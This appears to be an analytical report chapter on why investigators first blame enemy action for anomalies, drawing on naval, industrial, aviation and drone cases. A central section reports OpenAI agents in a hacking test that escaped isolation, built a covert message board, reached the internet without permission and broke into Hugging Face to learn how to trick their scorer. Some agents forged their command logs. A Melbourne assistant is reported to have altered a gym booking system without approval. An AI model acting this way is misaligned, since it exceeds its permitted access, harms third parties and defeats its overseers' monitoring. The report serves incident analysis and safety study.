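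The Navy was investigating itself, which is normally a reason for caution. But its conclusion was more embarrassing than the theory it replaced, so the Navy had little reason to invent it.

### A destroyer that seemed to lose its steering

At 5:24 in the morning on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker, the *Alnic MC*, in the busy Singapore Strait. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died. Another American destroyer, the USS *Fitzgerald*, had collided with a container ship off Japan two months earlier, killing seven.

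People suspected hacking almost at once. Admiral John Richardson, the head of the Navy, wrote that day that there were no signs of cyber intrusion or sabotage but that investigators would consider the possibility, according to The Washington Times (2017). Olson, a reporter for the military newspaper Stars and Stripes, writes that the speculation arose because hackers had broken into several American government databases and because people could not believe that two such collisions would happen in a row by chance.

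The most elaborate theory came from the Resilient Navigation and Timing (RNT) Foundation, which Goward leads and which campaigns for a backup to satellite navigation. In *Navy Vessels Jammed then Rammed by Spoofed Merchant Ships?* (2017), published the day after the collision, the foundation proposed that an attacker might distract a warship's crew with jamming and steer a merchant ship into it by spoofing. It noted that after hitting the *Fitzgerald*, the container ship had returned to its old course for about 30 minutes before turning back. But an ordinary autopilot left on would do the same. Six days later, in *Navy* (2017), the foundation called interference "unlikely, but possible" and said that human error was by far the most likely cause of nearly every kind of mishap.

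The Navy sent a cyber team to Singapore in Operation Orion's Hammer. USNI News' *Cyber Probes to be Part of All Future Navy Mishap Investigations* (2017) describes how the team copied the ship's computer and network data to look for signs of tampering, especially with the steering, which the crew had reported losing. Intelligence agencies also looked for signs that anyone had planned or claimed an attack. On 30 August, nine days after the collision, Richardson said that the inspections so far had found no evidence of a cyber intrusion.

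*Navy ‘Orion Hammer’ Investigation into USS John McCain Collision*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a think tank, includes a separate argument from the naval analyst Bryan Clark. He said a single cyber attack was unlikely to have caused the collision because the crew had several independent sensors and, since it was nearly dawn, could also have watched the surrounding ships by eye. This is a reasonable argument against an attack on the sensors, but it is weaker against an attack on the steering, because a crew that can see a tanker may still be unable to turn away from it.

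#### What had actually happened to the steering

The Navy published its findings on both collisions on 1 November (USNI News, *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report*, 2017). For the *Fitzgerald*, it described a build-up of small errors, such as watch teams disregarding established ways of tracking nearby ships. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent American accident investigator, published the fullest public explanation of the *McCain* collision almost two years after it happened.

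The helmsman had been controlling both the steering and the propellers. The captain ordered a second sailor to control the propellers from another station, the lee helm. In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the NTSB concluded that during the handover a sailor accidentally transferred control of the steering to the lee helm as well. The helmsman's wheel stopped working, so he believed the ship had lost steering, but someone at the lee helm could have steered it the whole time.

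Three other things made the mistake worse. The crew had put the steering system in a backup mode that lacked the usual safeguard against accidental transfers. The two throttles were set differently, which pushed the ship to one side. A control position at the stern briefly turned the rudder to port. Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision* summarises a separate investigation report, which found that the ships collided within three minutes of the sudden turn and that several sailors on watch had come from another warship with significantly different controls.

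PassageMaker reproduces the NTSB's finding that the electrical, mechanical and hydraulic parts of the steering and propulsion were not a factor. The cyber team had therefore gone to Singapore to explain a steering failure that never occurred. The helmsman's report was sincere, and it was consistent with hacking, since an intruder who switched control to another station would have left him with the same unresponsive wheel. An investigator who accepted "loss of steering" as fact would have been choosing between two wrong explanations, a hacker and a broken part.

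Investigators who agreed there had been no attack still differed over how much to blame the equipment. In an investigation on the shipping site gCaptain, ProPublica argues that the control system's design left sailors dangerously prone to this kind of mistake. The chief petty officer responsible for training them on the system had received less than an hour of instruction himself, and the Navy charged him with dereliction of duty.

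In this case, looking for enemy action does not seem to have delayed the other investigators, because a separate team did it while they worked. The Navy decided to do the same after every future accident. Vice Admiral Jan Tighe said the aim in Singapore was to "confirm cyber did not have anything to do with the collision". That wording leans a little towards ruling out a cyberattack, but a team that collects the data can still find evidence of one.

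The spoofing theory came up again in 2025, after the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* had a collision in February and a cargo ship, the *Solong*, hit a tanker chartered to the US Navy in March. RNT Foundation's *Recent US Navy collisions at sea* (2025) initially raised the possibility of spoofing, then added an update on 17 March. Tracks reconstructed from the ships' broadcast position reports seemed to show the *Solong* sailing straight into the tanker, without interference. Ships usually take these positions from satellite navigation, so if the *Solong* had been badly spoofed, its track should have appeared to miss the tanker, unless both ships had received the same false offset. This is good evidence against spoofing in the *Solong*'s case, but it doesn't apply to the carrier's collision.

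### A water pump and an address in Russia

On 10 November 2011, an Illinois state intelligence centre circulated a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". According to ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), the centre alleged that someone using an internet address in Russia had broken into a water utility's control system and switched it on and off until a pump burned out. ICS-CERT, the federal team that dealt with attacks on industrial control systems, learned of the centre's report only on 16 November.

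The story reached the press within two days. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cyberattack on Illinois water utility may confirm Stuxnet warnings* reported that the utility's computer logs contained a Russian address and that hackers were suspected of stealing customers' passwords from a software supplier. Federal officials said at the time that there was "no credible corroborated data" of a risk to infrastructure. IT World Canada's *No evidence of cyberattack on U.S. water facility* reports that ICS-CERT had found no evidence of an attack when it first looked at the log file.

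ICS-CERT then sent a team to the site with the FBI. They interviewed staff, inspected the equipment and analysed the logs. By 23 November, 13 days after the first report, they had rejected the intrusion theory. ICS-CERT (2011) later reported that the team had found no sign of a compromise and could account for all the foreign traffic. An independent inspector found that the pump had failed from physical and mechanical problems that developed over time.

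The login from a Russian address was real but harmless. Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who looked after the control system, had logged in while on holiday in Russia that June. The pump failed about five months later, and the state analysts assumed that the login had caused the failure. A telephone call to Mimlitz, whose user name was in the log, would probably have explained the login on the first day.

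According to RFE/RL, a Senate inquiry found that the state centre and an intelligence office in the Department of Homeland Security kept spreading the claim after the FBI judged it baseless.

### Sabotage that could pass for wear

People took the Illinois report seriously partly because a real attack of this kind had recently happened. The Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs* notes that sensitivity to attacks on industrial control systems had risen sharply since the Stuxnet malware was discovered a year earlier.

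Stuxnet attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges separate uranium gas by spinning it very fast. The malware changed the speed of the motors while showing operators recordings of normal readings. The centrifuges were an old, unreliable design that broke down fairly often anyway. An engineer at the plant who saw a run of breakdowns alongside normal readings would have had good reason to suspect bad parts or careless assembly.

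In June 2010, a Belarusian security company found unfamiliar malware on a customer's computers, which kept restarting. Over the following months, researchers in several countries worked out that its code looked for a particular arrangement of motor controllers and changed the motors' speed. The version they were studying had begun to spread about a year earlier. In November 2010, Iran's president acknowledged that malicious software had caused problems with some centrifuges.

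The code is direct evidence of sabotage because it contains instructions to disguise what it was doing, which no ordinary fault would produce. The amount of damage is much less certain. The usual figure of about 1,000 centrifuges is an outside estimate based on how many the plant removed, and some of those may have worn out naturally. There is also little documentation of what the engineers at Natanz believed at the time, so the case is stronger evidence that sabotage could be mistaken for equipment failure than that the engineers made that mistake.

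The case is still an uncomfortable precedent for anyone investigating an anomaly. If the malware had stayed inside the plant, investigators might have had no second clue, and the breakdowns might still be recorded as ordinary wear.

### Uranium on the wreckage

In the 1991 Gulf War, American commanders initially attributed some losses of tanks and other armoured vehicles to Iraqi fire. This was unsurprising, because the vehicles were fighting Iraqi units, often at night or in poor visibility.

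Investigators later found traces of depleted uranium on some of the wrecks. American forces used this very dense metal in anti-tank ammunition, which Iraq did not have. The rounds leave a slightly radioactive residue around the holes they make, and a radiation detector can pick it up. Residue around an entry hole therefore meant that an American gun had hit the vehicle, even where Iraqi fire had seemed likely.

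Even this test needs care. Some American tanks carried uranium rounds, and a fire on board could spread residue through the wreck, so the location of the residue matters. A vehicle might also have been hit by both sides. The residue would then prove that American fire hit it, but not which hit destroyed it.

By August 1991, nearly six months after the fighting ended, the Pentagon had raised its count of Americans killed by their own side from 11 to 35. Like the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, these deaths were cases of mistaken identity and count as ordinary faults. The evidence also survived unusually well, whereas a drone that crashes because of friendly jamming has no residue on it to show whose transmitter was responsible.

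### An airliner and a flock of birds

On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet flying from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, could not land there. It crossed the Caspian Sea with damaged controls and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's aviation authority said that day that, according to preliminary information, the aircraft had hit birds.

A bird strike was a possible cause, since they are common near airports and a bad one can make a jet lose control. But pictures from the crash site showed the tail full of small holes, which a bird strike would not cause. The crew had also lost satellite navigation near Grozny, where Russian forces were defending against Ukrainian drones. Within days, Azerbaijan's president said that fire from the ground in Russia had hit the aircraft, though not deliberately. Kazakhstan's preliminary report, in February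 2025, described damage from metal objects from outside the aircraft, without naming a weapon.

In October 2025, about nine and a half months after the crash, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that two Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the jet. His admission is strong evidence because it went against Russia's interest and matches the damage to the jet. Azerbaijan was not Russia's enemy, so this was hostile action only in the sense that a weapon caused the damage. It was probably another case of mistaken identity by the air-defence crews who fired.

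Here the early explanation protected the country whose missiles had done the damage, so that country had a reason to prefer it. But the wreckage at Aktau was in a third country, where Russia did not control the investigation.

### The drone that landed in Iran

Nobody has settled what happened to the RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American reconnaissance drone that Iran captured in December 2011. Iran displayed it within days, apparently in fairly good condition, and credited its electronic warfare specialists with the capture. American officials blamed a malfunction.

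Two US Naval Institute accounts of the drone's capture differ. USNI News, in its report on the Farsi Island boats, treated the capture as proof that Iran could spoof American navigation. Goward's article for the Institute presented this as an Iranian claim and added that American officials had said it was impossible. He also noted that a University of Texas professor showed how to do it a few months later, in the drone experiment described earlier.

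That demonstration undermines the claim that spoofing a drone is impossible in principle, but it doesn't show that Iran did it in 2011. The Texas team used the civilian satellite signal, while American military receivers can use an encrypted one that is much harder to counterfeit. It is not publicly known whether the RQ-170 was using the encrypted signal, or what the drone would do if it lost that signal.

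The drone's condition somewhat supports Iran's account, because a malfunction would more often end in a bad crash. But the evidence isn't strong, since the drone's programmed response to a lost link could also have brought it down gently. Both governments could be partly right if a fault cut the link and the drone then tried to return home using a false position.

Each side also has a reason to prefer its own account. Iran gains prestige if people believe it captured the drone by skill, while the United States would not want to admit that an opponent could steer its aircraft. The drone's logs would probably help, but Iran has the drone, and neither government has released flight data that outsiders could check. Given the evidence now public, it would be a mistake to cite the RQ-170 as a proven case of either spoofing or malfunction.

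### Comparing the cases

These cases are included because they are well known, partly because the first explanation was wrong or is still disputed. Hardly anyone writes a history of a crew that blamed jamming and was right, and sabotage that passed for wear is still recorded as wear. The cases therefore cannot show how often either mistake happens. More of them involve wrongly suspecting an enemy, but that does not mean this mistake is more common.

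None of these cases involves a misaligned AI system, and most of the machines had no learned software. Investigators had to distinguish an attack from weather, wear, bad design or human error, and they could usually look for a physical trace or a person's mistake. A wrongly learned goal would leave neither, so these investigations may have been easier than one involving misalignment.

The times in the table also measure different things. In the *McCain* case, within nine days the Navy had found no evidence of hacking, but the NTSB took almost two years to publish a full explanation of the collision. A commander deciding whether to keep using other ships of the same type would need both findings.

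| Case | First explanation, or an early one | Evidence that changed it or kept it open | Time taken | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning radars, 1967 | Soviet jamming | Reports from solar observatories | Not recorded, but apparently before any bomber took off | Radio bursts from the Sun |
| Gulf War vehicle losses, 1991 | Iraqi fire | Depleted-uranium residue on the wrecks | Nearly six months to the revised count of deaths | American fire |
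| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Breakdowns could pass for equipment failure | The malware's code | About a year after the version studied began to spread | Sabotage, with the amount of damage uncertain |
| Illinois water pump, 2011 | Russian intrusion | Logs, interviews and inspection of the pump | 13 days to reject the intrusion theory | Mechanical wear |
| RQ-170 drone, 2011 | Spoofing, according to Iran; malfunction, according to US officials | No public flight data | Still open | None agreed |
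| Boats near Farsi Island, 2016 | Iranian spoofing | Displays that matched the land the crews could see | 16 days to the first press report, five and a half months to the official findings | Navigation error, with poor leadership and planning |
| USS *John S. McCain*, 2017 | Hacking | Cyber inspection, then a reconstruction of who controlled the steering | Nine days to a provisional answer on hacking, almost two years to the NTSB's findings | Accidental transfer of steering, with poor training and oversight |
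| Azerbaijan Airlines jet, 2024 | Bird strike | Holes in the tail and metal objects from outside the aircraft | About nine and a half months to Russia's acknowledgement | Russian air-defence missiles |

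## How were intrusions by AI agents in 2026 first explained?

Unlike the investigators described so far, two companies in July 2026 were dealing with a misaligned AI system, though neither knew it at first. AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through a task by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face blamed an unknown attacker, but four days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found evidence that the agents were its own.

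### An attacker with an unknown model

Hugging Face gave the first public explanation in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. It did not know which language model the agents used, and it had reported the incident to law enforcement.

Much of this was right. The intruder was a swarm of AI agents, and Hugging Face noticed that they seemed to be running on software made for security research. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safety limits somebody had broken or a freely downloadable one without such limits. Both possibilities suggest that somebody had directed the model to attack Hugging Face, and they don't cover a model that had broken out of its own developer's test.

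Hugging Face's mistake was understandable, because criminals and governments often break into companies, and OpenAI later called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The mistake also did little harm to Hugging Face's defence, since closing the holes and replacing stolen passwords was the right response whoever the intruder was. The mistake mattered more at OpenAI, where the tests were still running.

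### How the two investigations met

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI was responsible for the break-in, but at that point it thought of itself as a possible victim. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.

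On 19 July a security monitor raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders linked it to ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI says nothing at that point indicated a connection with Hugging Face. This is plausible because the alert concerned different systems, but Hugging Face had by then published its description of a swarm that seemed to use security-research software.

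Responders discovered the connection the next day. They found Hugging Face credentials (digital keys to accounts and systems) among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

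Each match left some room for doubt. The agents had collected some credentials that others had accidentally exposed online, so two unrelated intruders could have picked up the same ones. The server address could have matched because an outside attacker had broken into OpenAI and used its systems to reach Hugging Face. Together, the matches made it very likely that both companies were looking at the same event, but did not show who had started it. OpenAI's responders had already traced the activity on their side to an OpenAI test.

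OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and made the finding public on 21 July. Its responders identified the source of the intrusion almost by accident, because they had contacted Hugging Face to get stolen keys replaced. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the server address. The two companies were already in contact on 17 July and might have made the match then if either had thought to compare evidence.

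### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had seen its agents misbehave well before the attack. In late May an internal team saw that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The agents had built the board inside a software library they shared, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

On 27 June a monitor alerted responders to agents scanning the research network. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were exchanging messages through the library and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator access to the library the day before the alert, but the responders apparently did not discover this until July.

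Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the library and caused an outage. The outage prompted the internal investigation that uncovered the compromise, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reports. Responders took the library offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and put a rebuilt library into service. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Within a day, agents had found another way to reach the public internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

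| Date | What people saw | What they concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report describes no decision to stop them |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network | Traced it to a test, and advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4–7 July | An outage, then signs that agents had administrator access | Rebuilt the library and resumed testing |
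| 16 July | Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Traced it to a test and began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Credentials that matched those stolen from Hugging Face | Concluded that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |

Nobody at OpenAI blamed an enemy in June. The on-call staff found the right source but underrated it. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that the test asked the agents to hack. Scanning a network is fairly normal in a hacking test, so it would not have seemed strong evidence that something had gone wrong. The messages were better evidence, because the agents were supposed to be working separately.

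According to OpenAI, responders found the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of it in early July and did not see the significance of the agents' communication. The repairs then fixed the flaw the agents had used but did not address their tendency to look for such flaws, so the trouble started again once the agents found a new route.

This resembles explaining away, except that the explanation is the test rather than a jammer. A drone unit could make the same mistake by blaming every odd flight on "the new software settling in".

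OpenAI found the matching credentials 23 days after the June alert. Hugging Face had not announced an attack during the first 19 of those days, so belief in an outside attacker can explain at most the last four. The comparison is a little unfair to the responders, because in June they had no break-in at Hugging Face to explain, though they did miss a chance to prevent it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but it is easier to detect an attack that engineers have already seen than a new one. A new rule may matter more. In June the test continued because nobody had shown that it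 needed to stop, whereas OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

Most of what is known about May and June comes from OpenAI. Its account is embarrassing enough to be believable, and iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who also say OpenAI noticed the attack only well after it was over. The account may still be incomplete, since Fortune (2026) describes another episode, involving OpenAI agents and a German wiki, that the company had apparently decided not to disclose.

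### What the agents were after

The first account of the agents' motive, which was the usual one in July, also needed correcting. It held that they had broken in to steal the answers to a test. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, described an AI looking for the answers to a "hacking exam", and The Decoder, which covers AI news, also described agents stealing solutions. OpenAI's report in August still described the agents as looking for solutions online.

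Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reached a different conclusion. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack.

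Each agent's task was to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves an attack has worked. Many of the tasks were impossible because the assigned flaw could not produce a working attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

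The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the calculated flags would have passed. An investigator who knew this but saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to explain the attack, because the agents had nothing to gain from it. Their written reasoning showed the false belief that led them to attack.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to look for motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had more than one:

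| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive in about 60 percent of cases and solutions or records in about 30 percent, so the story about stolen answers had some basis but was incomplete. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting closely, and they thought the two leading motives were often hard to separate.

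The agents' written reasoning also counts against an ordinary fault, such as a wrong address typed into the test. That mistake might have led them to attack Hugging Face believing it was their assigned target, but agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided that the activity was malicious and refused to join. By the definition used here, the attack was misalignment, and more specifically reward hacking.

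The tasks discussed on the message board provided one clue that did not depend on reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. An outside attacker controlling the agents would have had no obvious reason to favour the unsolved tasks. A drone unit could look for a similar pattern by checking whether its drones' detours depend on how hard the mission was or on where the enemy's transmitters were.

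#### How far to trust the findings on motive

The review had limited independence. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions in advance, and it could remove non-public information from the published version. The three investigators spent six days at its offices. They could not run the main model involved, and they did not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

Wijk and colleagues had far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The three saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule this out.

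Some of the records were also false. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had made the log show one command while they ran another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary, describes the examples found as easily noticed tests and says that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. More skilful forgeries would be harder to find, so the investigation may have missed some.

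The main finding holds up fairly well despite all this, because it does not depend on a single classification. The agents discussed the scorer in their private reasoning and on the board, and they assigned one another work on tricking it. The investigators told Forlini that "nearly all" of the agents' effort had gone into convincing the scorer (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

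### What a force without such records would lack

In its own investigation, Hugging Face used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the sequence of the attack and identify the credentials involved. When it disclosed the attack, it had not identified the model and gave no motive.

It also described some of the activity as decoys, which suggests an attacker trying to mislead the defenders. It may have had good evidence for this. But the message board shows hundreds of agents duplicating one another's work and trying things in case they were useful. That could leave similar traces without any intent to mislead.

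A military force would often have less evidence than Hugging Face had. A drone's control software doesn't normally write out reasons for its actions, so there would be none to recover even if the drone came back intact. A planning tool built on a language model may write out its reasons, but investigators can use them only if someone has saved them.

Suppose such a tool starts opening files on a neighbouring unit's network, and the force has a log of the tool's commands but not of its reasoning. If the tool is looking for facts it needs, the force could give it better access to data. If an intruder is directing it, the force could expel the intruder. If it is trying to find out how the software that checks its plans works, the force could retrain the model. The log may not show which of these is happening. Even at OpenAI, hiding the test answers more carefully would have done little to stop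 agents that already had them.

A model's written reasoning may not be a full or honest account of what drives it. In this case the agents worked hard to disguise their actions but did little to disguise their reasoning, which makes the reasoning more credible. Future models could disguise their reasoning too if they learn that investigators read it. The Decoder reports that METR has urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones.

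### A gym booking in Melbourne

A much smaller case in August got both labels almost at once. ABC News reported on 10 August that a Melbourne man had asked his AI assistant to book him a place in a popular early-morning gym class. The assistant altered the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list.

The next day, CybersecAsia's *First autonomous agentic attack documented in Australia* (2026) reported that researchers regarded the intrusion as Australia's first documented autonomous cyberattack. That same day, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, treated it as an example of "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour risks". The agency had already warned about such risks in its guidance on AI agents (ASD, 2026).

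The two descriptions are compatible, since one covers what happened to the booking system and the other covers why. The agency could suggest misalignment so quickly because the press had already reported whose assistant it was and what he had asked for. If the gym had found only a missing name on its waiting list, it might well have suspected a hacker or a dishonest customer. Both descriptions came from outsiders, so they don't show what the gym first thought.

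### What carries over to war

An army that found an intruder in its network during a war would probably be more confident than Hugging Face was that the attacker came from outside. Hugging Face assumed this in peacetime, with no particular opponent in mind. An army at war knows of an enemy with the motive and probably the means, so it has better grounds for the assumption and less reason to look for another explanation.

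Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during tests before release. A company that found AI agents in its network in September therefore had more reason than Hugging Face did in July to ask whether a developer had lost control of a test. Likewise, an army should be readier to suspect its own or its allies' agents if any of them can reach the affected network.

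Organisations in war will also hold different parts of the evidence. Suppose two allied armies share a supply network. One discovers that somebody has been reading its ammunition records, and it reports a cyberattack. In the other, a technician notices that an AI agent planning fuel deliveries has been opening files it doesn't need. If the first army classifies its report and the second puts the technician's note in a maintenance file, nobody will compare them. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence using a few credentials, a server address and an account name. Allies could exchange similar lists without first agreeing on who was to blame, although secrecy might make even this difficult.

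Other features of the case would be much harder to reproduce in war. Both companies wanted the intrusion to stop, and they could contact each other. OpenAI had preserved over a thousand long transcripts in English that was readable, though sometimes garbled. It could also shut down its tests without leaving anyone undefended, whereas a commander often can't do that with an air-defence system.

The incident also does not show how often deployed systems would behave this way, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and software used in the company's products could reduce its tendency to break into systems outside the task by more than a hundredfold. Those are OpenAI's own figures, and military users might run models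 with different safeguards.

In a war, the runaway agent might also belong to the enemy. The victim would be right about whose system had attacked it but could wrongly assume that somebody had ordered the attack. Eight days after the intrusion ended, OpenAI said publicly that it had been unintentional, and the company later let outsiders read the agents' reasoning. Few people would believe an enemy government that made the same claim during a war, and the government would have to reveal how its systems worked to prove it.

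## Why can the enemy explanation outlast the evidence for it?

An army at war has good reason to suspect the enemy first. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), a Ukrainian officer describes Russian drones that turn back towards the last place they had a stable signal. His unit can switch a jammer on and off to keep such a drone circling until it runs out of fuel. The drone's crew would see much the same thing as the crew of the reconnaissance drone, and would be right to blame the enemy.

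Blaming the enemy becomes an error when people keep doing it after the evidence changes, for example after a technician finds that the jamming alarm was broken.

People may also start out too confident that the enemy is responsible. Censor.NET's *Fiber-optic cable breaks, manufacturing defects, and "friendly fire"* quotes Vladyslav Voloshyn, a Ukrainian military spokesman, on intercepted conversations in which Russian troops discussed their drone losses. They reportedly blamed technical problems and manufacturing defects for nearly a quarter of the losses, broken fibre-optic cables or dead batteries for a fifth, and fire from their own side for a sixth, which is about 60 percent in total. Voloshyn speaks for Russia's opponent, and outsiders can't check the intercepts. But if the figures are even roughly right, a Russian crew that blamed Ukraine for every lost drone would be wrong more than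 half the time.

### When the first diagnosis ends the search

Some of the best evidence on how a first explanation stops people from looking further comes from medicine, where an autopsy can show that a diagnosis was wrong. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber et al., 2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors, 90 of which injured the patient, 33 of them fatally. According to the summary in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, faulty thinking contributed to about three quarters of the errors, sometimes together with organisational failures. The most common mental error was premature closure, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives.

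All 100 cases were errors, so they can't show how often stopping early does harm. Doctors also stop early when they are right, which is most of the time. *Possible, Probable, Sure, Wrong*, on the American patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet, gives typical estimates of the overall diagnostic error rate as 10 to 15 percent. It also warns of hindsight bias in this kind of research, since reviewers who know a case ended badly may judge the doctor's reasoning too harshly.

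In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, researchers gave some students misleading information about a case. The misleading information led to wrong diagnoses, partly by making students stop too soon. Students spent less time on a case when this information came early. Similarly, the word "jamming" at the top of an incident report might make an engineer spend less time on the flight log. Armies could test this by having some engineers read the log before they see the crew's explanation.

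A small simulation study, *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, links first impressions to delay more directly. Junior doctors reached the right diagnosis in 57 of 67 sessions, typically in about four minutes. Those who anchored, or stuck too closely to their first idea, tended to take longer. The size of the effect is unclear because the published estimate, 0.2, lies outside its confidence interval of 0.5 to 3.0, so at least one of those numbers must be a misprint.

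#### People often discount too little

Experiments on explaining away complicate this picture. Participants typically learn that either of two causes can produce an effect, then hear that the effect occurred and one cause was present, and judge how likely the other cause is. Rottman and Hastie reviewed such experiments in 2014 and found that people often lower their estimate of the other cause too little.

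In the drone example, learning that someone was jamming should lower the probability of a wrong goal from about 2.1 percent to 1.5 percent. A commander who discounts too little might lower it only to 1.8 percent, and would then suspect the software slightly too much. This counts against the simple explanation that people overlook bad software because learning about a jammer makes them discount that possibility too heavily.

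In the experiments, researchers tell people what both causes are, whereas a drone crew in a real incident has to think of the second cause for itself. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981), a study of how psychology affects military intelligence, describes an experiment in which people received a diagram of everything that could go wrong with a system, but some got a version with parts missing. Even experts failed to notice gaps that should have been easy to see, and their judgements suffered. The Department of Defense's list of causes of failure has a similar gap, because it doesn't name misalignment. Crews may therefore be more likely to overlook the possibility of a wrong goal than to consider it and misjudge it.

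A checklist could fill that gap. Ely, Graber and Croskerry suggest that doctors use general checklists to make themselves reconsider a diagnosis, and specific ones to cover conditions they must not miss. This is a proposal rather than a trial result. It seems more promising than just warning people about bias, because Heuer reports that people usually remain biased even after researchers explain the bias and urge them to avoid it.

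### An enemy who leaves no trace

Enemy interference is hard to rule out because enemies try to hide what they do. If a search finds no transmitter, someone can always say that a competent enemy would have switched it off. Heuer wrote that once people assume deception, the hypothesis is "almost immune to disconfirmation", since they can make almost any evidence fit it. His example is the CIA's trouble deciding whether Yuri Nosenko, an apparent Soviet defector, was genuine. Heuer also thought people find an enemy's plan a more satisfying explanation than accident or blunder, because a plan is orderly and they readily believe enemies are devious.

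The argument that the enemy may have hidden the evidence is partly right. Suppose one in ten cases of interference leaves no trace, and a search always detects the others. In the earlier example, interference was present on about 97 percent of the sorties that ended in a detour. If a search after one of these detours finds nothing, that probability falls to about 76 percent, so interference is still the better guess. But the probability of a wrong goal rises from about 2 to 6 percent. A commander who attributes the failed search to good concealment and leaves both probabilities unchanged is making a mistake.

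A belief can also survive the discovery that the evidence for it was false. Heuer describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones. The researchers told some that they were doing well and others that they were doing badly, regardless of their answers. Even after the researchers admitted this, people kept believing what they first heard about their ability. A crew that learns its jamming alarm was broken might likewise keep blaming jamming.

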